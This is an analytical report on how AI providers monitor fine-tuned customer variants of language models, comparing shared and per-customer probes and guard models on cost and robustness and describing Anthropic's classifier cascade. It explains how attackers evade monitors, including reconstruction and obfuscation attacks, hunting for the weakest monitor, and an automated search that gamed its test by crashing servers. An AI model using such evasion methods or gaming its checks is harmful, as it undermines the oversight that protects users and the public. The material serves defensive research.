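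3. Continue training the SAE on the large model.

The SAE isn't good enough after the second step. When Chen and colleagues transferred one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because the small model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the SAE can't cover everything in the larger model.

The saving appears in the third step. Between two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the transferred SAE needed 30% to 50% fewer operations than a new one to reach about 90% explained variance. This count includes the operations used to fit the maps, but not those used to produce the activations. For SAEs with few features, fitting the maps took more operations than it saved.

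Chen and colleagues' twofold saving is much smaller than the 160-fold reduction in tokens for the Mistral SAE, probably because a chat model differs less from its own base model than from a model of another size. Chen and colleagues used only general web text and models from the same family, so their saving may not hold for chat traffic.

Activation oracles are also worth sharing across deployments. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip to train one for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. Training a separate oracle for each of 500 variants of the larger model would take 45,000 hours. In the secret-word test described earlier, dedicated oracles also did worse than a shared one.

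### Hundreds of labels for a probe

Fitting a probe takes very little computation, but labels are a larger expense. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) ran at most 500 examples through a model and then fitted a linear probe in under a minute on one GPU.

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many labels are enough. Four language models wrote training conversations for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting replies that could injure someone, and checking whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each task had four to six kinds of test conversation. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples and noted when doubling the data no longer raised the AUC by more than 0.01. These are the results for Gemma-3-27B:

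| Task | Examples needed | AUC on other kinds of generated conversation | AUC on other kinds of real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 with three of four generators | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 350 or more | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last two columns give results for probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others, and these results explain most of the difference in how many examples each task needs. For a single kind of conversation, all three tasks were about equally easy, and a probe made half of its total improvement with 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind. But examples of one high-stakes situation helped with other high-stakes situations much more than examples of one way to disobey an instruction helped with other ways.

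A company can use the same test to decide whether it needs training data from a new customer. It trains a probe on the kinds of conversation it already has and tests the probe on some of the customer's conversations. If the AUC is high, more labels from that customer would do little to improve the probe.

More data can't always make up for not knowing what kinds of conversation to expect. When the generators received only a task definition and one example, the instruction-following probes averaged an AUC of only 0.71, even with 590 examples. Describing the expected conversations to the generators helped.

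Real products need more than a few hundred examples, mainly for testing. Kramár and colleagues trained their main Gemini probes on 3,175 examples but used more than 60,000 to set thresholds and measure errors. Many of these were easy to obtain, such as ordinary traffic or automatically generated variations on known attacks, but cybersecurity experts had to write and label the original attacks.

Longer prompts can raise the cost of training a probe more than additional examples do. Kramár and colleagues attribute the 22-fold cost of training on long prompts to having to keep moving data in and out of the chips' memory, which couldn't hold the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens. Once someone finds a probe design that needs training only on short prompts, every narrow probe can use it to avoid this cost.

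### A cost model for 5 and 500 variants

Suppose a company monitors N customer variants and updates its model U times a year, counting the first release. Customers fine-tune again after each update. Under both approaches, the company designs a probe and labels a common set of training examples. Under the narrow approach, it also adds examples from each customer and fits a separate probe for each variant. All the prices below are illustrative:

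| Cost | Price | General probe | Narrow probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: design and common training data | $250,000 | once | once |
| T: a customer's test set, 800 labels at $5 | $4,000 | for each variant | for each variant |
| C: checking a variant and setting its threshold | $500 | for each variant and update | for each variant and update |
| L: a customer's training data, 400 labels at $5 | $2,000 | never | for each variant |
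| F: fitting a probe | $100 | for each update | for each variant and update |

The costs in the first year are:

general = S + U·F + N·(T + U·C)

narrow = S + N·(T + L + U·C + U·F)

With four updates, this gives:

| | 5 variants | 500 variants |
|---|---|---|
| General probe | $280,400 | $3,250,400 |
| Narrow probes | $292,000 | $4,450,000 |
| Extra cost of narrow probes | 4% | 37% |

With 500 variants, the company fits 4 probes a year under the general approach and 2,000 under the narrow one. Despite this 500-fold difference in fitting, the narrow approach costs only 37% more, because most of the expense is testing, which makes up $3 million of the general probe's $3.25 million.

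In later years, the company can reuse its test sets if the labels describe the prompts, and the extra cost falls to 20%. But if the labels describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it flatters the user, someone has to label the model's new replies after each update.

If the company tested a general probe on only 50 of the 500 variants, it would spend about $550,000, an eighth of the cost of fitting and testing a narrow probe for all 500, but it wouldn't know whether the general probe worked on the other 450. Even a small fine-tuning job can make a probe less reliable. In the refusal experiments by Bakker and Louizos, fine-tuning on 256 examples lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. Duan recommends checking monitors by default whenever the weights change, first trying a repair that doesn't need labels, and retraining only if that fails.

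The cost model also uses a low fitting cost, F. If every probe had to train on long prompts and F rose 22-fold to $2,200, the narrow approach would cost $8.65 million, about 2.7 times as much as the general one. For guard models that read a written policy, F is zero because nobody retrains them, and the cost of writing the policy replaces L, but each customer still needs a test set and checks.

Attack testing is an exception to this pattern because its cost depends on how many different tools the company has. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break one version of Anthropic's detection system. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost $173,600 for one shared tool. Repeating it for 500 narrow tools would cost $86.8 million, far more than all the other costs in the model. A company would probably test only a sample of them, since probes built from mostly the same data are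 likely to share many weaknesses.

### When a narrow tool pays for itself

The narrow approach costs about L + U·F more for each variant, which is $2,400 in the first year and $400 in later years. To be worth the money, a narrow probe has to reduce the cost of errors by more than that:

yearly gain = messages × (fall in false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + share of harmful messages × rise in recall × cost of a missed harm)

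Suppose a customer sends a million messages a year, almost all of them harmless. A narrow probe lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, and each false alarm costs 50 cents in reviewers' time and lost business. If recall stays the same, the probe prevents 5,000 false alarms a year and saves $2,500, just over its extra cost in the first year. It breaks even at 960,000 messages in the first year and 160,000 in each later year. A customer with 100,000 messages a year would never break even, while one with ten million would save $25,000 a year.

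These figures depend heavily on recall. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 of the customer's million, and each missed case costs $10,000. A narrow probe that raises recall by five percentage points gains another $50,000, but one that lowers it by five points, perhaps because it is too specialised, loses $50,000 and wipes out the gain from fewer false alarms.

A company may struggle to tell which of these has happened. With 400 harmful test examples, a measured recall of 75% could easily be off by four points in either direction. Running both probes on the same examples gives a more precise comparison, because only the examples where they disagree affect the measured difference.

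How much a false alarm matters also depends on the customer. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Gemini, they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as the rate on harmless security requests. That makes sense for a public chatbot that receives few security requests, but those requests are a security firm's ordinary traffic. The firm would therefore gain more from a narrow probe than another customer with the same number of messages.

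The company can also add the customer's examples to the shared training set and keep one probe. It would still pay for the labels but not for separate fitting, and other customers with similar traffic might benefit. The results for ExpGuard, the guard model for finance, medicine and law, suggest that this can provide much of the benefit of a separate probe. A separate probe would then be worth building only if it outperformed the improved shared one by enough to justify the extra cost.

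### Automating labels and probe design

Language models are already making narrow probes cheaper. A model can write a training set of 600 conversations, each 500 tokens long, for about $3 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Suppose automation lowers L to $50 and F to $10, while testing costs stay the same. A narrow probe would then cost only about $90 more per variant in the first year and would pay for itself at 36,000 messages instead of 960,000. For 500 variants, the narrow approach would cost 1.4% more than the general one.

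Automation can also help with design. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. Engineers still had to build a reliable automatic test and fix it when the search exploited its mistakes. In a related search for new attacks, AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the test counted a missing reply as a success.

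Probe design is worth spending money on under either approach. Choosing the best design instead of a plain linear probe lowered the weighted test error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while keeping the best of 100 training runs typically lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points. The company pays for the design once but would have to repeat the 100 runs for every narrow probe.

Testing is harder to automate. If one language model writes both the training and the test conversations, the test will miss any kind of harm that the model didn't include. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of the spam emails a model wrote for them were very similar to one another. Checkervarty used real data for many of the tests and had two language models check the labels for harmful replies and instruction following, but people still verified 30% to 40% of those examples by hand. If such checks remain necessary, automation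 will make narrow probes cost only slightly more than a general one, but neither approach will be cheap.

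## Which approach holds up better against misuse?

One monitor shared by all customers is usually the safer choice, because a company can test it far more thoroughly than it could test hundreds of separate ones. But an attack that gets past the shared monitor works against every customer's deployment. Separate monitors reduce that risk less than you might expect, since monitors built from the same data on the same model tend to fail together. Combining different kinds of detectors in one shared system works better. With either approach, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and its monitor at the same time.

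### One weakness everywhere

The case against sharing one oversight tool across deployments comes from an old dispute about Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly was dangerous because most of the world's computers had the same flaws. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because so many machines shared the flaw they exploited. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that reaches the spares too. The paper recommended using more than one operating system.

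A company that uses the same monitor for every customer takes a similar risk. Someone who finds a wording that the monitor scores as harmless can use it on every product built on the model. People can also share the wording online, although it doesn't copy itself from machine to machine as a worm does.

The replies to Geer also apply to monitors. Dave Aucsmith, answering him in *Monoculture*, pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft because variety is expensive, even though a design defect could ground every plane of one type. Bruce Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, criticised the 2003 report he had co-written. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and antivirus software, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of its billion or more possible targets. He also thought that two operating systems were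 little better than one, and that one system set up by experts was safer than two set up by less skilled people.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) later applied the idea to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelling two firms that hire one after the other from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared ranking. If both use the ranking, the second firm gets the next name on the list, even though a fresh look at the remaining candidates might have found someone better. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the ranking can be the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, and still leave both with worse hires on average than if neither had used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave.

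Neither result applies directly to monitors, because customers don't compete for the same messages. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies a closer parallel, in which every decision-maker rejects the same individual. If a shared monitor mistakes a toxicologist's ordinary questions for poisoning plans, it will block her at every customer, and she can't avoid the mistake by switching to another.

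### Equal expected failures, different worst cases

Suppose a new attack has a 10% chance of getting past any one monitor, and a company has five customers. The table compares one shared monitor with five separate ones. In the last column, the attack has a 5% chance of exploiting a weakness common to all five monitors. Otherwise, each monitor fails independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%.

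| | One shared monitor | Five independent monitors | Five monitors with a common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of customers exposed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of all five exposed | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one exposed | 10% | 41% | 28% |

The expected damage is the same in every column. Independent monitors make a total failure 10,000 times rarer, but they make the attack four times as likely to work somewhere.

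Whether separate monitors hold up better than a shared one depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to disrupt every service at once needs all five monitors to fail, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one to fail and can try each customer in turn. With 200 independent monitors, at least one would almost certainly fail. Schneier made the same point about networks, writing that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components. Separate monitors could therefore increase the risk of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, even if they were perfectly independent.

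### Separate monitors that fail together

Bommasani and colleagues measure shared failure with a ratio:

homogenization = observed rate at which all systems fail together / product of their separate failure rates

The ratio is 1 for the independent monitors in the table, 10,000 for the shared monitor and about 5,000 for the monitors with a common weakness. A common weakness that causes only half of each monitor's failures therefore removes nearly all of the protection against total failure.

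Even people working separately make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same missile-defence program without discussing it. Every program was right on more than 99% of a million tests, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

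AI systems show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and counted 429 joint failures, compared with a predicted 115. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying guard models from several vendors may therefore add less variety than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some likely reasons: vendors train on overlapping public text, start from common base models and test on the same benchmarks.

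Imperfect variety can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But a vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best model got 91%.

A company's narrow monitors would probably have even more in common than these systems do, because they would use the same probe design, read activations from closely related models and learn mostly from the same harmful examples. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues on credit and census records, classifiers trained on the same examples generally failed on the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples, although average accuracy was almost identical. Sharing a pretrained model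 had mixed effects, but linear probes on a shared model failed together more than fully fine-tuned copies did, for both images and text.

These were ordinary errors, not attacks. An attacker looks for common weaknesses on purpose, so the overlap under attack could be larger.

### Nine hours of testing for each monitor

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic. Testing separate monitors for 200 customers as thoroughly would take about 347,000 hours, or 174 people working full time for a year. Few companies would pay for that. If a company instead split the original 1,736 hours equally, each monitor would get less than nine. Anthropic's testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious weakness they discovered, so testers with only nine hours might well have missed it.

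A company could test a few narrow monitors and apply the repairs to all of them, but this works only to the extent that the monitors have the same weaknesses. Otherwise, testing one reveals little about the others. If the monitors do share weaknesses, separating them gives little protection against an attack that exploits those weaknesses.

A shared monitor also attracts more attackers, because anyone who beats it can misuse every customer's product. Geer made this argument about Windows, which had nearly all the users and drew nearly all the attacks. But the extra attacks also help the company, because it sees more attempts and can repair the monitor for everyone at once. To get the same protection from 200 narrow monitors, it would have to refit and retest each one.

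Using many monitors also creates more chances for setup mistakes. The US Air Force faced a similar choice in 2007, when it was moving to nearly identical software on all new desktop computers. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008) reported the conclusions of a workshop on the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. The workshop's experts believed that most attackers got in through badly configured machines, although they had no data to confirm it. A single, carefully built configuration would leave fewer such openings, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead. They also warned that attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself, which identical machines share.

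An engineer setting up a monitor might keep a threshold from an older model or leave a rule out of a policy. If each of 200 monitors independently had a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be 87%. A shared monitor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because each customer still needs a suitable threshold.

Narrow monitors can also miss misuse they weren't trained to detect. A recipe site's monitor may not check for malware, but the model behind the site can still write it, so an attacker can go there instead of to a software company with a malware monitor. A company that uses narrow monitors therefore still needs a general one for severe harms, unless the model can't help with them.

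### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Monitors matter more when a model refuses less. A customer with no bad intentions can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2024. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The training data came from five ordinary datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

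The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of the harmful requests. After a short LoRA run on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions, it answered between 34% and 59%. When asked how to rob a bank, one fine-tuned version gave a plan that began with researching the bank's security.

A company would be unwise to judge the risk of fine-tuning from a customer's subject. Training on mathematics or medical questions left Llama's refusals almost unchanged, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning the same Llama model on the same set of mathematics problems substantially reduced its safety. The difference may come from how each team trained the model. Chance also matters. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, the share of harmful requests the model answered differed by up to 26 percentage points.

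The company would want to rely more on its monitor after such a change, just when a probe may have gone stale. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to the original chat models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The result depended heavily on which token the probe read:

| Token the probe reads | Harmful requests missed after refusals weakened | Harmful requests from new sources caught, original models | Harmless requests that sound harmful flagged, original models |
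|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's request | at most 3% | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token before the model's reply | 39% (median) | 97–99% | 47–83% |

A probe on the last token before the reply seems to measure how likely the model is to refuse, so its scores fall when refusals weaken. The scores fell most on requests that the fine-tuned model answered, so the probe was most likely to miss harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

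Suppose a fine-tuned model receives 1,000 harmful requests and answers 400, and its monitor misses 390 of the 1,000. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 156 harmful answers would get through, rising to 390 if they overlapped completely. A monitor that missed 3% of the requests would let through at most 30.

Choosing a better token helped more than training a new probe for each variant. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the average scores of harmful and harmless requests were, relative to the spread of the scores. In models with weakened refusals, the old probe kept 38% of its original separation on the last token before the reply, while a new probe reached 67%. On the last token of the request, the old probe kept all of its separation.

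However, the table shows that a probe at that token missed between 49% and 73% of the harmful requests from new sources, even on the original models, at the threshold set on the training sources. Part of its near-perfect score on the main test came from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. On new sources, it also kept only 84% of its separation after refusals had weakened. The company would need more varied training data before relying on this probe.

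The less stable token can still serve as a warning, because among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the separation at that token fell roughly in proportion to refusals. A company can therefore run stored prompts through each customer's variant, without generating any replies, to see which variants to investigate first. Levels of separation aren't comparable between different models, so the company would have to compare variants separately for each chat model it serves.

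Both results suggest that a fine-tuned model can stop refusing a request it still represents as harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism near the output that produces refusals. A provider that runs its customers' training jobs can try to prevent this damage. The training method in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA on the mathematics problems, and its mathematics results were still competitive.

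Fine-tuning also weakens the case for testing one system thoroughly. If experts spend 1,736 hours testing a chat model and its probe, their results don't fully apply to a fine-tuned variant that refuses less and has different activations. Results for a guard model that reads only text remain more applicable, because fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the guard model's weights or the request it reads.

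### Different detectors in one shared system

A company can give every customer the same system and still have some variety between copies. For ordinary software, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended installing the same programs everywhere and using automated tools to vary them. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random memory addresses, so an attack that relied on a particular address would often crash the program instead of taking it over.

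For monitors, a more useful kind of variety is to check each message with detectors that work differently, such as a probe and a guard model. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks, and the system blocks a message if either one flags it. An attack then gets past both 1% of the time if the detectors fail independently, or 5.3% of the time if they share a weakness like the one in the earlier table. Both rates are lower than the 10% for one shared monitor, and much lower than the 28% or 41% chance that an attack beats at least one of five separate monitors.

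Running two different detectors at every customer protects better against misuse than giving each customer a different one, because the attacker has to beat both detectors at any customer. If each customer has a different detector, the attacker can look for the weakest.

The benefit of combining detectors depends on choosing ones that fail differently. At Anthropic, the errors of a probe and a guard model were more independent of each other than those of two guard models, even though the probe and guard model had learned from the same kind of data. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that safeguards around one model tended to fail on the same harmful behaviours, largely because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. Two linear probes on the same activations would probably be a poor pair. Training detectors on separate samples of the data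 might help a little, but Bommasani and colleagues found that this advantage shrank as the samples grew.

Each added detector can also block harmless messages. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless traffic, together they flag up to 2%, so the company has to raise their thresholds or combine their scores. A narrow monitor that a customer adds to the shared system has the same problem, but it can catch harms specific to that customer without creating a gap elsewhere, as long as it can't cancel the shared detectors' flags.

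## What do AI companies do now?

The AI companies with the best-documented monitors share one set of detectors among everyone who uses a model. When they treat customers differently, they mostly change the rules, and they do so for groups such as vetted security researchers rather than for individual customers. The clearest example of a tool built for one company is Rakuten's privacy detector, which reads a separate small model instead of the one that answers users. Companies have tested their activation probes on models they released themselves, so these tests don't show how a probe performs after a customer fine-tunes the model.

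### How Anthropic screens Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic calls its monitors Constitutional Classifiers because their training data comes from a constitution, a set of written rules about what the model may help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Language models write conversations that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

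The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past it:

- A reconstruction attack splits a harmful request into harmless pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to put them back together.
- An obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

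These tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but only 32% with one trick and 49% with another. An attacker who finds a disguise that weakens the model less would get more useful answers.

Anthropic's first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A reply about food flavourings looks suspicious next to a prompt that sets them up as code words. The exchange classifier was harder to beat but needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the compute because it had to read all the traffic.

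The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model being monitored.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one start with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards an intermediate score for those words, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

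Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, and they weighted each token's training error by how harmful the probe thought that token was:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, and the sum is over all tokens in the exchange. Suppose three tokens score −3, −3 and 3. The third gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is barely penalized for giving the harmless first two tokens low scores. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the correction applies to the third token, which would have caused a false alarm.

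The probe reads every layer of the model. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, it missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. It nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, while adding almost no compute. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

### The production system

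The finished system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, which reads the text.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result is too high.

The combination is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

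Suppose the system refuses any request with a final score above zero. A chemistry student's question might score 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, for a final score of −0.7, so the system answers it. A disguised request for a weapon might score 3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, because the disguise works better against the classifier, which reads the text. The final score is 1.2, so the system refuses the request, though the classifier alone would have allowed it.

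The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they let through far fewer attacks than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the test set, which inflates the results a little. The effect is probably small, because equal weights did almost as well for this pair.

Anthropic tested the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The classifier and the combined score therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged, so the probe would have been unusable if it had refused requests on its own at that threshold.

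The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Test queries | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
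| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses less compute. The 3.5% is relative to the first system's compute, not the model's. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with almost 24% for the original classifiers.

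The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table, because it is based on a single weakness found in the final system. If that system had been exactly as weak as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been no better than the cascade of two text classifiers, a result this good would have occurred about half the time. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards for testers changed over the course of testing.

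No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak (one attack that works on all eight questions) for the final system. Testers hadn't found one for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such attack exists.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate it published for the original classifiers in 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured from the version of that system in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

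### What carries over to the next model

In this design, the probe is specific to one model, but almost every other part can be reused with other models. The probe reads all of Sonnet 4.5's layers, including the late ones that fine-tuning tends to change most, so Anthropic has to refit it for a new model. The text classifier doesn't use activations, so it can be used with other models. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that protected different Claude models because they think the robustness of the whole system depends mostly on the classifier.

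The constitution and the training conversations can also be reused. To train a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers took the conversations they had used for the text classifiers and had another classifier score them. About a quarter of the conversations were enough, and adding more didn't help. Most of the resource-intensive work for a new probe is therefore already done, apart from the testing.

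All of Sonnet 4.5's traffic went through the same probe and the same classifier in this trial. That works well for screening requests about weapons of mass destruction, where hardly any customer needs an exception. It works less well for a chemistry company, because the probe is more likely to flag scientific content by mistake. The second stage will clear many of those false alarms, but the probe's score still counts for 55% of the final decision, so a falsely high score makes a refusal more likely.

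### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic makes exceptions for cybersecurity and biology. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations that work in cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards.

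Nobody has fine-tuned Fable or Mythos for a customer, so they aren't customer variants in the sense used so far. Given identical weights, a probe fitted to one would work equally well on the other. Anthropic could then use the same representation and detector for both and change only the policy or the threshold. It could also train a second classifier for vetted users or switch one off. Anthropic has announced what users can do, but not which of these methods it chose.

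Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous version, gives the most detail on which requests the model answers and which go to another model. Fable 5.1 answers questions about medicine and elementary biology, but requests for life sciences research and development go to one of Anthropic's Opus models. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in software, but Opus handles requests to write code that exploits a flaw, test a network by attacking it, or search compiled programs for weaknesses.

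The exceptions are also limited by field. A biologist in the Life Sciences Verification Program gets Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research, while all the other safeguards stay on. Security teams apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, also offers advanced cyber capabilities on cheaper models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In effect, Anthropic keeps a small number of rule sets and assigns customers to them, which takes far less testing than keeping a separate rule set for every customer.

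Sending flagged requests to another model makes false alarms less harmful. If the biology classifier flags a student's homework question, the student gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. This allows Anthropic to use a much broader classifier than it could if every flag ended the conversation.

The false alarms still reduce performance, and comparing the two products is an unusually direct way to measure the effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two have the same weights, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, although scores also vary from run to run. On a science benchmark in the 5.2 release, the gap was only 0.7 points (75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable).

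### Changing the rules for everyone

Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it did this on purpose, so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. The revision took several weeks:

1. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company.
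2. It produced new training data from the new rules.
3. It retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be put to harmful use.

In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the classifier misses, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better judgement and how much from being less strict.

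The same problem affects the cybersecurity figures. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a new rule that allows users to search for software flaws, which would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had not improved.

Rules trained into a classifier are slower to change. Anthropic needed new data and another round of training for this revision, while a guard that reads a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, could have received the new rules the same day. But once Anthropic had retrained the classifier, every Fable user benefited at once.

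A failure also affects every user at once. Soon after the June launch, someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that Fable had returned with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This single fix restored access for all customers, but the 99% figure applies to a known attack and is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block new ones.

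### Vetted users and private data

Companies can also limit who gets a model, which they tend to do when they don't yet trust their monitors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Fable 5 as the first step towards wider access, which better classifiers had made possible.

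OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber capabilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A request to test a bank's network looks the same whether it comes from the bank's contractor or from a thief, so no amount of training on the text will enable a monitor to tell them apart. A company can tell them apart by vetting customers to establish who they are. Vetting doesn't help if a thief steals the contractor's account, which is a reason to keep monitoring vetted users too.

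Monitoring deployed models requires access to their conversations, which many large customers don't want a supplier to keep. By default, Anthropic stores Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. Its planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitors check the stored prompts and replies, and the customer's staff do any human review unless the customer and Anthropic agree otherwise. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and began introducing it in stages in autumn 2026.

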